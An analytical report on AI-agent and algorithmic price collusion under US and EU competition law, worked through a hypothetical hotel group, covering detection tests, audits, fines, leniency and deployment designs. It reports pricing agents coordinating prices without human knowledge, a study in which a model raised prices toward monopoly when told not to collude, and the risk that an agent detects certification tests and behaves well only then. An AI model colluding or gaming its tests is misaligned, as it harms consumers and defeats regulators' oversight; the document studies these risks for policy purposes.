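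*Protecting consumers from AI-powered collusion*, published in Economic Policy, describes a test proposed by the economist Joseph Harrington for detecting hotels that agreed to adopt the software together. If firms have such an agreement, the software's prices should rise as more of them adopt it, and adopters should on average charge more than non-adopters. Suppose the users in a town charge €112 when three of its ten hotels have the software and €128 when seven do, while the others stay near €110. An authority would have good reason to investigate, but it would first have to rule out that the more expensive hotels adopted the software later.

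US and EU law differ most in how they treat messages between competitors' agents. If one company's agent tells a competitor's agent that it will charge €140 during a trade fair, and the competitor's agent charges the same without replying, an EU competition authority can presume that the competitor used the message in setting its price. A US plaintiff would have useful evidence of an agreement but might not be able to prove one.

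### Why agents that only watch prices escape both systems

Harrington (2018) explains in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion* that US courts look for an overt act of communication, while these agents use only prices and other ordinary market data. The managers who installed them did not expect collusion, so they reached no understanding with anyone. A plaintiff would have to argue that the programs themselves had a meeting of minds.

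Harrington doubts that a court would accept this, citing the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese Room". A person who knows no Chinese but has a good enough rulebook could answer questions written in Chinese without understanding them. A program might likewise coordinate prices without understanding what it was doing. Even a program that understood its own actions would still have to grasp that its rival was keeping prices high because it expected the program to do the same.

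Language models weaken that argument somewhat, because an agent's notes may contain its exact reasons for expecting a neighbour to stay at €140. But those notes are private, so the plaintiff still cannot point to any communication with the neighbour.

The EU gap is narrower than the US one. A concerted practice under Article 101 does not require a meeting of minds, so it does not matter whether software can understand anything. The case fails only because the agents had no contact. *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion* (Brambilla, 2025) examines this gap, using the name "Digital Eye" for algorithms that reach coordinated prices without human input.

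Courts have tolerated tacit collusion largely because they cannot think of a workable order to stop it. In 1988 Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, asked how a court could tell a firm to set prices without regard to its competitors' likely reactions. MLex (2026) reports that the law professor Eric Posner saw the same difficulty with AI agents, which can read rivals' prices on the open web. A US Senate bill, the Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act, avoids the difficulty by covering only non-public competitor data. That leaves out programs that learn to collude from public prices, as *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* (2024) points out.

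### Three proposals to close the gap

Harrington thinks software removes Breyer's difficulty because a court can test a program, whereas it cannot see the strategy in a manager's head. He would ban outright any pricing algorithm that supports high prices by rewarding rivals that keep prices up and punishing those that cut them. Investigators would read the code or, where that reveals little, feed the program different rival prices and record how it responds. Harrington expects the ban to do little harm, because firms can estimate demand, adjust to it quickly and tailor prices to customers without influencing their rivals' future prices.

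He would judge such a ban by how much more often it catches colluding algorithms than competitive ones. Suppose a test flags 80% of colluding agents and 10% of competitive ones, and 5% of all pricing agents collude. Among 1,000 agents, the test would flag 40 that collude and 95 that don't. A ban on every flagged agent would punish more than twice as many innocent firms as guilty ones.

The ban would also miss high prices that no agent enforces, like most of those in Tran and Yu's tests. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) shows that near-monopoly prices can arise even when neither seller makes threats and each tries to maximise its own revenue. It is enough for one seller to use a common type of learning algorithm and the other to set its prices with that algorithm in mind.

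Even punishment is hard to define. With one kind of trained agent in Tran and Yu's study, a seller gained by cutting its price up to 5% and lost by cutting it 20%, so whether an investigator found punishment would depend on the size of the cut they tested. When a hotel matches a neighbour's lower price, it also gives guests a cheaper room today while discouraging the neighbour from cutting again. The same act is both useful and harmful, whereas Harrington assumes that courts can separate the two kinds of behaviour.

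*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) proposes that agents pass a behavioural test before they make market decisions. It bases this on experiments in which a small DeepSeek model set prices against a copy of itself. When the prompt told the model to avoid collusion, its average price rose from $1.67 to $1.90, close to the monopoly price of $1.925, while its profits fell. Directly altering the model's internal activity moved its profits from almost competitive to highly collusive levels. Another AI model that read its reasoning estimated the probability of collusion at 32–34% throughout.

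This is good evidence that a test should measure prices and profits rather than rely on prompts or written reasoning. The proposed certificate would use secret, regularly updated tests against varied rivals and lapse if the firm changed the prompt or retrained the model. The evidence that reasoning agents in general are predisposed to collude is weaker, since the same study found that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 responded better to instructions not to collude.

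Certification raises practical problems too. An agent might detect the test and behave well only during it, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests. A hotel that adjusts its prompt every week would keep losing its certificate, while a certificate for the underlying model would be weak evidence of how that hotel's agent behaves. The expense might also push small hotels towards a few certified vendors, which would make shared software more common.

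Another approach, first proposed in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), is to audit the prices that firms actually charged. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) measures calibrated regret. For each price a hotel charged, the auditor takes the nights when it charged that price and estimates how much more it would have earned by charging a different price.

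On nights when both Lyon hotels charge €140, hotel A earns €4,200 but could have earned €5,400 by dropping to €100, so its regret is €1,200. When both charge €100, it has no regret, because raising its price would have cut its profit from €3,000 to €800. A competitive seller's average regret should shrink towards zero, so a hotel that stayed at €140 for a year would fail the test.

The calculation depends on the hotel's costs. A actually spends €40 on each occupied room. If it persuades the auditor that the figure is €65, both prices appear to earn €3,150 on the €140 nights, and the calculated regret falls to zero. Hartline and colleagues found that Q-learning programs that kept prices high could pass the audit this way, and they recommend that regulators investigate what costs are reasonable in the industry.

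An auditor must also estimate how many rooms hotel A would have sold at €100. The earlier version of the audit required sellers to try every possible price occasionally. The refined version drops this requirement and instead makes the assumption least favourable to the seller about prices it never tried, which may disadvantage a hotel that seldom changes its rates. A bigger objection is that an honest manager who matches the neighbour's €140 by hand would also fail the audit. Lawmakers would have to either hold software to a stricter standard than people or make tacit collusion illegal for everyone.

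Legislators could instead limit what agents see. Keppo and colleagues found that prices were lower when one agent could not see its rival's past prices. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) argues that rules should separate the information a seller needs to set good prices from information that predictably helps rivals coordinate. But a hotel needs its neighbour's current rate to set good prices, and that same rate predictably helps the two hotels coordinate.

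Of the three main proposals, audits look the most useful because they can catch agents that keep prices high out of habit as well as agents that punish rivals for cutting prices. An authority could use audits to choose which firms to examine, then test those firms' agents with a forced price cut and order changes to their goals or data where needed. Fines for failing an audit would be premature until the error rates in real markets are known. In the US, both Harrington and Mazumdar (2022), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, would rely on section 5 of the FTC Act, but the FTC would have to overcome *Ethyl*, which requires more than parallel conduct. Denmark could try ordering such changes under its market-investigation power.

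### What a violation would cost the hotel group

Suppose the New Jersey case covers 600,000 room nights sold by all the defendants, and the arrangement added $20 to the price of each. Guests lost $12 million, which US law trebles to $36 million, plus their lawyers' fees. Any one defendant may have to pay all of it, and the Supreme Court held in 1981 that a defendant who does cannot make the others contribute. If the group sold only 100,000 of the nights, its trebled share would be $6 million, but it could owe the full $36 million. If the other hotels settle for $9 million in total, the court subtracts that after trebling, and the group faces the remaining $27 million. Because of this risk, defendants often settle even when they have good arguments.

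The European Commission calculates its fines from sales. Suppose the group's affected sales in France and Denmark were €50 million a year and the conduct lasted two years:

1. The Commission takes a percentage of one year's sales for gravity. At 15%, that is €7.5 million.
2. It multiplies this by the two years, which gives €15 million.
3. It adds an "entry fee", here another 15% of one year's sales, or €7.5 million.

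The total is €22.5 million. The Commission's guidelines allow up to 30% for gravity and 25% for the entry fee, which would bring the total to €42.5 million. The Commission can add more to deter a very large company, up to 10% of worldwide turnover, which for this group is €1.8 billion. The Commission does not have to deduct anything the group paid in the United States.

This difference affects cartels' incentives. In a model by Harrington that Garra describes, a fixed fine does not change the price a cartel settles on, but damages that grow with the overcharge lower it. The EU fine varies, but mainly with sales, so a cartel that adds €5 to a room rate and one that adds €20 face similar fines. However, the Commission can fine companies for exchanging information even if the exchange raised no prices, whereas a US guest who lost nothing cannot recover treble damages.

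European guests can also sue. If the overcharge was 10% of the group's sales, they lost €10 million over two years and can recover that with interest, but not triple damages. Cartel members are jointly liable in the EU too, though one that pays more than its share can recover the excess from the others.

Other penalties depend on what else the agent did. The percentages below set the AI Act's maximum fines because, for this group, they exceed the Act's fixed amounts of €35 million and €15 million.

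| Rule | Maximum | For the hotel group |
|---|---|---|
| Sherman Act, criminal | $100 million, or twice the gain or loss if that is more | $100 million, since twice the loss is $24 million |
| EU competition law | 10% of worldwide turnover | €1.8 billion |
| AI Act, banned practices | 7% of worldwide turnover | €1.26 billion |
| AI Act, transparency duties | 3% of worldwide turnover | €540 million |
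| DMA | 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated breaches | None, as it is not a gatekeeper |

Fines are usually far below these ceilings. Malloch, Green and Rudra, lawyers at Linklaters, report that the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA in July 2026.

Individuals can go to prison for up to ten years under the Sherman Act. The EU has no criminal cartel offence, but France can imprison people for up to four years and Denmark for up to 18 months, or six years in the most serious cases. These offences require personal fault, so an employee who knew nothing of the agent's conduct should not be criminally liable.

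A firm that confesses first can avoid much of this liability. The Justice Department does not prosecute the first company to report a cartel, and a federal statute lets that company pay only single damages on its own sales if it also helps the plaintiffs. That would reduce the group's bill from $36 million to $2 million. The Commission waives the whole fine for the first company to report and cuts it by 30–50% for the next one that brings valuable evidence. The immune company must still compensate its own customers. The group would have to apply to each authority separately, because neither authority's promise binds the other.

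### Which conflicts are real

US judges recognise a conflict with foreign law only in narrow circumstances. In *Hartford Fire* (1993), British reinsurers argued that their conduct was lawful in Britain, but the Supreme Court applied the Sherman Act because they could have obeyed both countries' laws. In 2021, an appeals court dismissed a price-fixing case against Chinese vitamin C makers because Chinese law had required them to coordinate export prices. EU law does not require any hotel to fix prices, so the hotel group cannot expect the same treatment.

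Data sharing under the DMA does not create a conflict either. Google must give competitors search data in Europe, and a US judge has ordered it to share similar data in the US. Booking must give a hotel group access to data from the group's own listings, which does not include rivals' data. If 20 hotels authorised the same vendor to collect their data from Booking and the vendor pooled it to set prices, both US and EU competition law could apply, and the DMA would not excuse the arrangement.

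The Ninth Circuit gave more weight to hotel staff overriding their pricing software than the Third Circuit did. Under EU law, liability depends mainly on whether the hotel had contact with its rivals. Overriding the software does not count against a hotel under US or EU law.

Supervising the agent's messages can be riskier in the US than in the EU. If a manager reads a rival's proposal in those messages, a US plaintiff gains evidence of knowledge that it might otherwise lack. In the EU, the group risks liability even if nobody reads the messages, so supervision mostly helps. The two systems conflict here only if the manager learns of the proposal and does nothing. Rejecting it promptly and telling a lawyer protects the group under both.

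US and EU rules on agents as tools could come into conflict. The Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's shopping agent as the shopper's tool under the anti-hacking statute, while the EU's AI Act makes the agent's supplier responsible for design and transparency. Perplexity can comply with both, because the statute concerns who entered Amazon's computers and the Act concerns who built the system. But the court left room for a different answer if an AI company controls its agent more closely. To get a certificate for Android's sensitive features in Europe, a vendor may have to show that it monitors its assistant and can stop it remotely. A US site owner could then use the vendor's certificate application as evidence of control. Google's draft certification terms, due in February 2027, will show how likely this is.

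Logs are a more immediate problem. The group needs them for its defence in the EU, and Crowell & Moring's *Room Rate Roulette* (2026) also advises US hotels to preserve evidence of independent pricing decisions. But a plaintiff seeking treble damages can demand the logs in discovery, along with any risk file that records a failed test. For most records, this is a risk of keeping honest files, not a true conflict between US and EU law.

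Producing an agent's records for a US lawsuit can create a true conflict between US and French law. A US judge can order a corporate group to produce documents held by its French subsidiary, while a 1968 French law makes it a crime to send commercial documents abroad for use in foreign lawsuits outside treaty channels. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that the French law does not stop an American judge from ordering production. French prosecutions are rare, so the group would probably obey the judge. The conflict long predates AI agents, but an agent that logs every message and price gives plaintiffs far more to request.

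US privilege generally protects confidential legal advice from a company's in-house lawyers, but the CJEU held in *Akzo Nobel* (2010) that such advice is not protected in Commission investigations. The group should therefore have an outside lawyer qualified in the EU order any test of its agent, and should also involve US counsel.

The most serious conflict specific to agents could arise when a company reports its own violation. If the group finds that its agent and a rival's exchanged rates for New Jersey and Lyon without any employee knowing, it can report this to the Commission and save €22.5 million. But the US leniency programme is for companies that admit a crime, and there may have been no crime if no human intended anything. The group might then be unable to limit its US damages to $2 million, while the Commission's published decision would alert American plaintiffs, who could seek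 $36 million.

The conflict would disappear if US courts decided that two programs cannot make an agreement without human knowledge, because the guests would then have no claim under section 1 of the Sherman Act. If the courts decided that programs can make such an agreement, the group would have to weigh immunity from European Commission fines against treble damages in New Jersey.

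## How firms with global agents are responding

Courts have not settled whether two programs can make an agreement, but firms already have to choose how to build and release their agents. Most choices trade money or speed against legal risk. The hotel group can choose from six main designs or combine them.

### Six designs and how they fail

The simplest design is one agent that follows the strictest rule everywhere, so the group tests one version and trains its staff once. Disclosures add almost no cost, since telling a guest in Nevada that she is writing to an AI takes one sentence. Following the strictest rule on pricing tools costs more. The Danish authority treats tools that urge users to raise below-average prices as risky, while *Gibson* leaves Nevada hotels largely free to take a vendor's recommendations. If such a tool would add 1% to $60 million of yearly room sales in Nevada, giving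 it up would cost the group $600,000 a year in sales. The design does not work where no single rule is the strictest. For example, New York prescribes the wording of its price notice, so the EU's notice about personalised prices does not satisfy it.

Regional versions avoid that problem but require more testing. Separate versions for New Jersey, Nevada, France and Denmark, each updated monthly, need 48 release tests a year instead of 12. The agent also can't choose its settings by the hotel's location alone, because competition law depends on where the hotel is and the AI Act on where the person reading the message is. If a travel manager in Copenhagen asks for rooms in New Jersey, the agent needs the US settings for pricing data and the EU's AI notice, which it would omit if it considered only the hotel's location. If the versions share a memory, a rival's rate picked up by the Nevada agent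 can also influence prices in Lyon.

The group could also release the agent late in the EU, or not at all. Suppose the agent would earn an extra €3 million a year in France and Denmark, and the group would risk the €22.5 million fine calculated earlier. Delaying a year is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of that fine by more than 13 percentage points. Waiting is unlikely to do that, because most of the risk comes from settings the group controls. An agent released only in the US would also still email buyers in Copenhagen. Delay makes more sense for a gatekeeper, because releasing a feature can oblige it to open that feature to rivals.

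Human approval of each deal is practical for corporate contracts but not for room rates. If 100 hotels reprice five room types every hour, staff must check 12,000 changes a day, which takes 100 hours at 30 seconds each. Reviewing the 800 largest corporate contracts for ten minutes each takes 133 hours a year. A reviewer can catch a room mispriced at 90 kroner, and an email that she properly checks and sends herself needs no AI notice. Review fails when people approve everything, and the 90% acceptance rate alleged in Atlantic City became evidence against the hotels. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026) describes a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies, which found that only 12.4% require a person to review individual AI decisions. Nearly half of those have not worked out how to do it in practice.

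A vendor can keep separate data and models for each client, but each model then has less data to learn from. A hotel with two years of records has only two records of an annual local trade fair, while a vendor with 50 such clients in the city could pool 100. Separation does give the vendor a defence that engineers can demonstrate. Yardi (2025) says it won in California because its software "by design cannot" use one client's confidential prices to recommend another's.

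Keeping clients' data separate does not prevent coordinated pricing if the vendor gives every client the same pricing rule. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) gives an example that needs no shared data. A vendor tells every landlord in a market to raise rents by 20%, and each landlord, guessing that the others got similar advice, safely raises them by 10%. Separation is harder still for vendors of language-model agents, because clients with separate data and memories usually share one underlying model.

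Contracts can shift some of the cost between vendor and deploying firm. In a useful contract, the vendor promises not to use other clients' unpublished data, lets the hotel check, and hands over logs. The cost of a fine is harder to shift. If the group pays €300,000 a year and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, the cap covers 1.3% of a €22.5 million fine. A small vendor could not pay more even without the cap, and courts may refuse to enforce an indemnity for a deliberate infringement. A contract also does not bind guests or authorities, as landlords found when they paid to settle the RealPage cases.

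### Will EU rules spread to agents elsewhere?

The law professor Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules become global without a treaty. A company that must meet EU standards to sell in Europe may find it cheaper to meet them everywhere, which is the de facto effect. The de jure effect follows when other governments copy the rules, often because companies that already comply lobby for it.

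Bradford sets five conditions. The market must be large, the regulator must be able to enforce its rules, and the rules must be strict. The target must also be inelastic. The Network Law Review describes this as regulation not reducing demand much, while *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* stresses that producers cannot easily move their business elsewhere. The product must also be non-divisible, so that a separate EU version would cost too much.

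| Condition | Hotel group's agent | General-purpose AI model | Assistant built into a gatekeeper's phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large market | Met | Met | Met |
| Capable regulator | Met for competition law, less so for the AI Act | Unproven, as the first cases are only starting | Met |
| Strictest rules | Met for contact between rivals, not for damages | Mostly met | Met |
| Firm cannot easily leave | Met, since hotels cannot move | Partly met | Not met, since the company can withhold the feature |
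| Separate version too expensive | Not met | Mostly met | Not met |

How far EU rules spread depends mostly on how easily a firm can vary its product by country. A hotel group can change an agent's data feed, tools and instructions for one country in an afternoon, but a developer would have to spend heavily to train a second large model for Europe. The Brussels Effect theory therefore predicts that EU duties on models, such as testing and documentation, will spread further than duties on the firms that use them. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, similarly expected parts of the draft AI Act to spread, both through firms applying them abroad and through other governments copying them.

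The EU meets the capacity condition less fully for the AI Act than it appears to. World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind* argues that until the EU has its own means of assessing systems, it will probably rely on methods developed where the systems come from, mainly the United States. In that case, some of the influence would run from the United States to the EU.

There is little evidence so far of a Brussels effect in AI. Hajdari reports that 13% of the 2,973 companies studied have a formal AI governance framework, 53% of those cite the AI Act in their governance disclosures, and 47% of the companies citing it have their headquarters outside the EU. That is about 96 non-EU companies, or 3% of those studied. Citing a law in a disclosure is also much easier than changing a product to comply with it.

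### What the pricing vendors changed

RealPage's settlement with the Justice Department mainly ended its use of rivals' current non-public data to set prices. RealPage says the settlement "essentially commits" it to changes it had been making for over a year, with no disruption for customers. Common Dreams reports that RealPage let clients exclude non-public data from their recommendations even before the settlement.

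Landlords' lawyers called the federal RealPage settlement minor. Taft's *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing* describes the federal case as "much ado about nothing" and tells landlords to carry on "mostly with business as usual". Michelle Mantine, a lawyer quoted in CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Reshapes Multifamily Rent Pricing Rules*, called the settlement "a reemphasis, not a rewrite". Critics also considered it minor and objected for that reason. Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project called it "lipstick on a pig" and argued that fixing prices with public data is still price-fixing.

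The American Antitrust Institute criticizes RealPage's settlement with the Justice Department because it mainly restricts how the company uses its clients' non-public data and still lets it collect them. The settlement also allows landlords to enter what they have learned about their competitors, and the software to use that information to recommend prices. In a town with a handful of large landlords who talk to each other, this exception could undo much of the settlement's effect. The institute asked the Justice Department to monitor rents in the affected cities and reopen the case if they stayed above the competitive level.

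Reed Smith's *Algorithmic pricing under pressure* lists what the redesign required of RealPage: retraining within 180 days, an antitrust compliance officer, yearly staff training, audits and annual certifications, in addition to a monitor that RealPage pays for. RealPage says it had already made most of the changes, which suggests that the settlement itself added little to its costs, but the original product may still have been quite different from the redesigned one. Nobody has published a measurement of how the changes affected rents, which would be better evidence of their importance than lawyers' descriptions.

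RealPage also shows that pricing software can be adapted to different jurisdictions. It advertises its products as "configurable to meet evolving legal requirements", and those requirements already vary by state. Its Nevada settlement lets it use non-public data from the state if the data is at least three months old and pooled across at least ten properties (Shapefin, *RealPage Reaches Settlement with State of Nevada Regarding Revenue Management Software*). The stricter federal settlement also applies there, so the state's limits matter mostly as a minimum. RealPage went to court to challenge New York's stricter statute, which also covers public data (CRE Daily, *Rent Pricing Lawsuit Faces New York Challenge*).

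Yardi defended its existing design. In August 2024 it published the logic behind its recommendations (Yardi (2024)), and it later won the California case on the evidence of its source code. The core claims against it in Seattle are still going ahead (PYMNTS (2026)).

Landlords that have settled can still face new suits. Greystar said it accepted its federal settlement to clarify the government's interpretation of the law, according to ProPublica. In the summer of 2026, a San Francisco tenant sued it under a city ordinance over its alleged use of both vendors' products. Morgan Lewis' *Algorithmic Rent Pricing Litigation Expands Under New State and Local Laws* (2026) explains that such suits reuse facts from the RealPage litigation and that some local laws impose recurring penalties for each flat. A vendor's redesign protects clients only against claims over later use.

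### Features withheld from Europe

On 8 June 2026 Apple announced Siri AI, a new version of its assistant, and said it would not offer it on iPhones and iPads in the EU. Apple argues in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that releasing it there would oblige the company to let any rival assistant read messages, make purchases and control other apps without adequate safeguards. Apple had proposed a "Trusted System Agent", an intermediary through which rivals would reach the same functions, and an 18-month rollout, but the Commission refused.

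Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only", because nothing in the DMA stops a company from launching a product. He described the rollout plan as a request for an 18-month exemption, during which no other AI agent would have had an equal chance of being chosen by iPhone users (ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026)).

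Both descriptions fit the facts. Apple was free to launch if it also opened the features, but it would not open them on the Commission's timetable. Siri AI is available in the EU on Macs and on Apple's Vision Pro headset, whose operating systems the Commission has not designated under the DMA. So Apple seems to object to sharing the features with rivals, not to offering the assistant itself. The example also shows that a company can divide a product by device within one market, since a customer in Lyon can use Siri AI on her laptop but not on her phone.

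Apple may also have had other reasons to wait. According to van Genabith's *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (2026), Mark Gurman of Bloomberg sees the delay as pressure on the Commission. In *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026), mobiFlip suspects that the product was unfinished, since its test version still lacked many languages, including German, and guesses that it will launch in Europe in spring 2027. By October Apple no longer complained that regulators refused to engage and said it was working "constructively" with the EU (mobiFlip's *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU* (2026)), though it was still not selling its new HomeView device there.

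Apple previously delayed its Apple Intelligence features in the EU, where they reached iPhones in spring 2025, about five months after the US launch. Meta brought its AI assistant to the EU in March 2025, a year and a half after the US, following a dispute over using Europeans' posts as training data. In 2024 it also stopped licensing its multimodal Llama models to companies and individuals based in the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. Developers can therefore withhold models as well as features, which weakens the case for a Brussels effect on models. Withholding is an easier choice for a model whose files anyone can download, because the developer cannot switch off its features later.

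Google's experience suggests that negotiating with the Commission can win concessions. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) compares the Commission's April draft on opening Android to rival assistants with its July decision. Between the two, the Commission moved the deadline from early 2027 to August 2027 and added the certificate for sensitive features, under which Google may also suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of serious harm to users. In its earlier decision on Apple, the Commission said that a gatekeeper may not choose who benefits from interoperability. The Google decision now gives Apple a good argument for a similar certificate.

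Meta changed its WhatsApp terms only in the markets where regulators forced it to. It exempted users with Italian or Brazilian phone numbers from its ban on rival assistants after authorities in those countries intervened, and it later offered paid access in Europe. It did not extend these concessions worldwide, as firms do when EU rules have a "Brussels effect".

Buying through an agent is also more advanced in the US, though law may not be the reason. *Integrating AI Assistants and Agents*, a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, describes how shoppers could buy from Etsy, Walmart and Shopify merchants inside ChatGPT, and lists a competing standard from Google. The Autorité de la concurrence, France's competition authority, found that shoppers in France could not yet buy this way, though elsewhere in the same summary it says only that such services "may not yet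 be available". It names missing data standards, a lack of established protocols and shoppers' habits as barriers. It estimates that AI agents account for under 5% of traffic to e-commerce sites, and thinks this could reach 20–25% by 2030.

Most large model developers accepted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which is voluntary but offers a recognised way to show compliance with the AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the full code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, objecting that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. This pattern fits the theory, since a developer can document and test a model once and use the results everywhere.

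### Betting on which rules will last

A firm that expects the EU to retreat under US pressure has a reason to delay compliance. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. That December the US Trade Representative named European firms, including SAP, Spotify and Mistral, that could face restrictions in response. The Federal Trade Commission's chairman had also warned US technology companies that weakening Americans' privacy or security to satisfy foreign laws could violate section 5 of the FTC Act, which makes it slightly riskier for them to apply a European rule worldwide.

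So far US pressure has not stopped the DMA. In June and July 2026 the Commission issued its Android decisions and a fine against Google, all under the DMA, and its WhatsApp order under competition law. The case for an EU retreat rests on the AI Act's postponed deadlines. Late technical standards explain much of that delay without any US involvement, though Shaping Tomorrow's trend newsletter *After the Ratchet* (2026) presents it as an early rollback driven partly by US trade pressure. The newsletter's stronger point is that the postponement came in the seventh of ten planned "simplification" packages, so more changes are likely.

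Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. A federal ban on state AI laws, which the House passed under Republican control in 2025, now looks less likely. Any new statute on pricing algorithms would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. Congress has little control over the trade pressure, because the Trade Representative can impose tariffs under an existing statute without a vote.

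It makes sense for firms to build the parts of an agent that are hard to reverse to the strictest rule and to vary the rest by region. A firm can easily change a notice or a spending limit if the law changes. But if it trains a model on rivals' confidential rates and a court objects, it has to retrain the model and cannot undo the sharing.

### What each type of firm will probably do

These forecasts run to the end of 2027. All are inferences from the behaviour and incentives described above, and the percentages are rough judgements.

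| Type of firm | Inference | Confidence | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Sells the same main models in the US and EU, documents them to EU standards, and switches off some agent features by region | 75% | Two of the largest developers keep their main model out of the EU for over six months, or train a separate one for it |
| Pricing vendor | Stops using rivals' current non-public data to set prices, but keeps one pricing method for all clients | 80% | A large vendor openly returns to pooling, or an authority forces vendors to give competing clients different pricing methods |
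| Retailer or hotel group | Automates prices on both continents, but keeps human approval for large contracts | 70% | Most large groups let agents close major corporate contracts alone |
| Gatekeeper | Delays assistants with deep access to EU phones, then releases them with a certification scheme for rivals | 65% | Apple still withholds Siri AI from EU iPhones at the end of 2027, or launches it without opening comparable access |

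The forecast for gatekeepers is the least certain because it depends on a negotiation between a few people. The forecast for vendors is the most certain because both US and EU enforcers have objected most to pooled current data.

### A design for the hotel group

The group should build its own agent on a supplier's model and handle anything involving competitors the same way worldwide. The pricing agent would use only the group's own records and rates any guest can see. A separate agent would negotiate with buyers, and neither could write to a rival hotel. The group can afford this with its €18 billion turnover, and its own hotels produce enough data for the agents to learn from.

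The negotiating agent should identify itself as an AI to everyone, so the firm doesn't have to work out where each buyer is. The prescribed New York wording and the EU notice about personalised prices would depend on the guest's region. Staff would approve corporate contracts above €50,000, and those staff should have no role in setting room rates.

The group has no good reason to delay its European launch, because the design already avoids the conduct that EU competition law treats more strictly than US law does. It should run the release tests once on the common core, then check each region's notices separately. Building its own agent makes the group a provider under the AI Act, but for an agent that sells rooms, a provider's duties are mostly to give notices the group would give anyway.

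The main drawback of this design is that the group gives up the vendor's recommendation tool, which it could probably have used in Nevada. In the earlier example, that costs $600,000 a year, which is worth paying if it lowers the yearly chance of a $36 million judgment by at least 1.7 percentage points. Giving up the tool probably lowers the risk that much if many neighbouring hotels share it and nearly always follow its recommendations. If the tool works only from public rates and few neighbours use it, the reduction is probably smaller, and the group could reasonably decide to keep it in Nevada.
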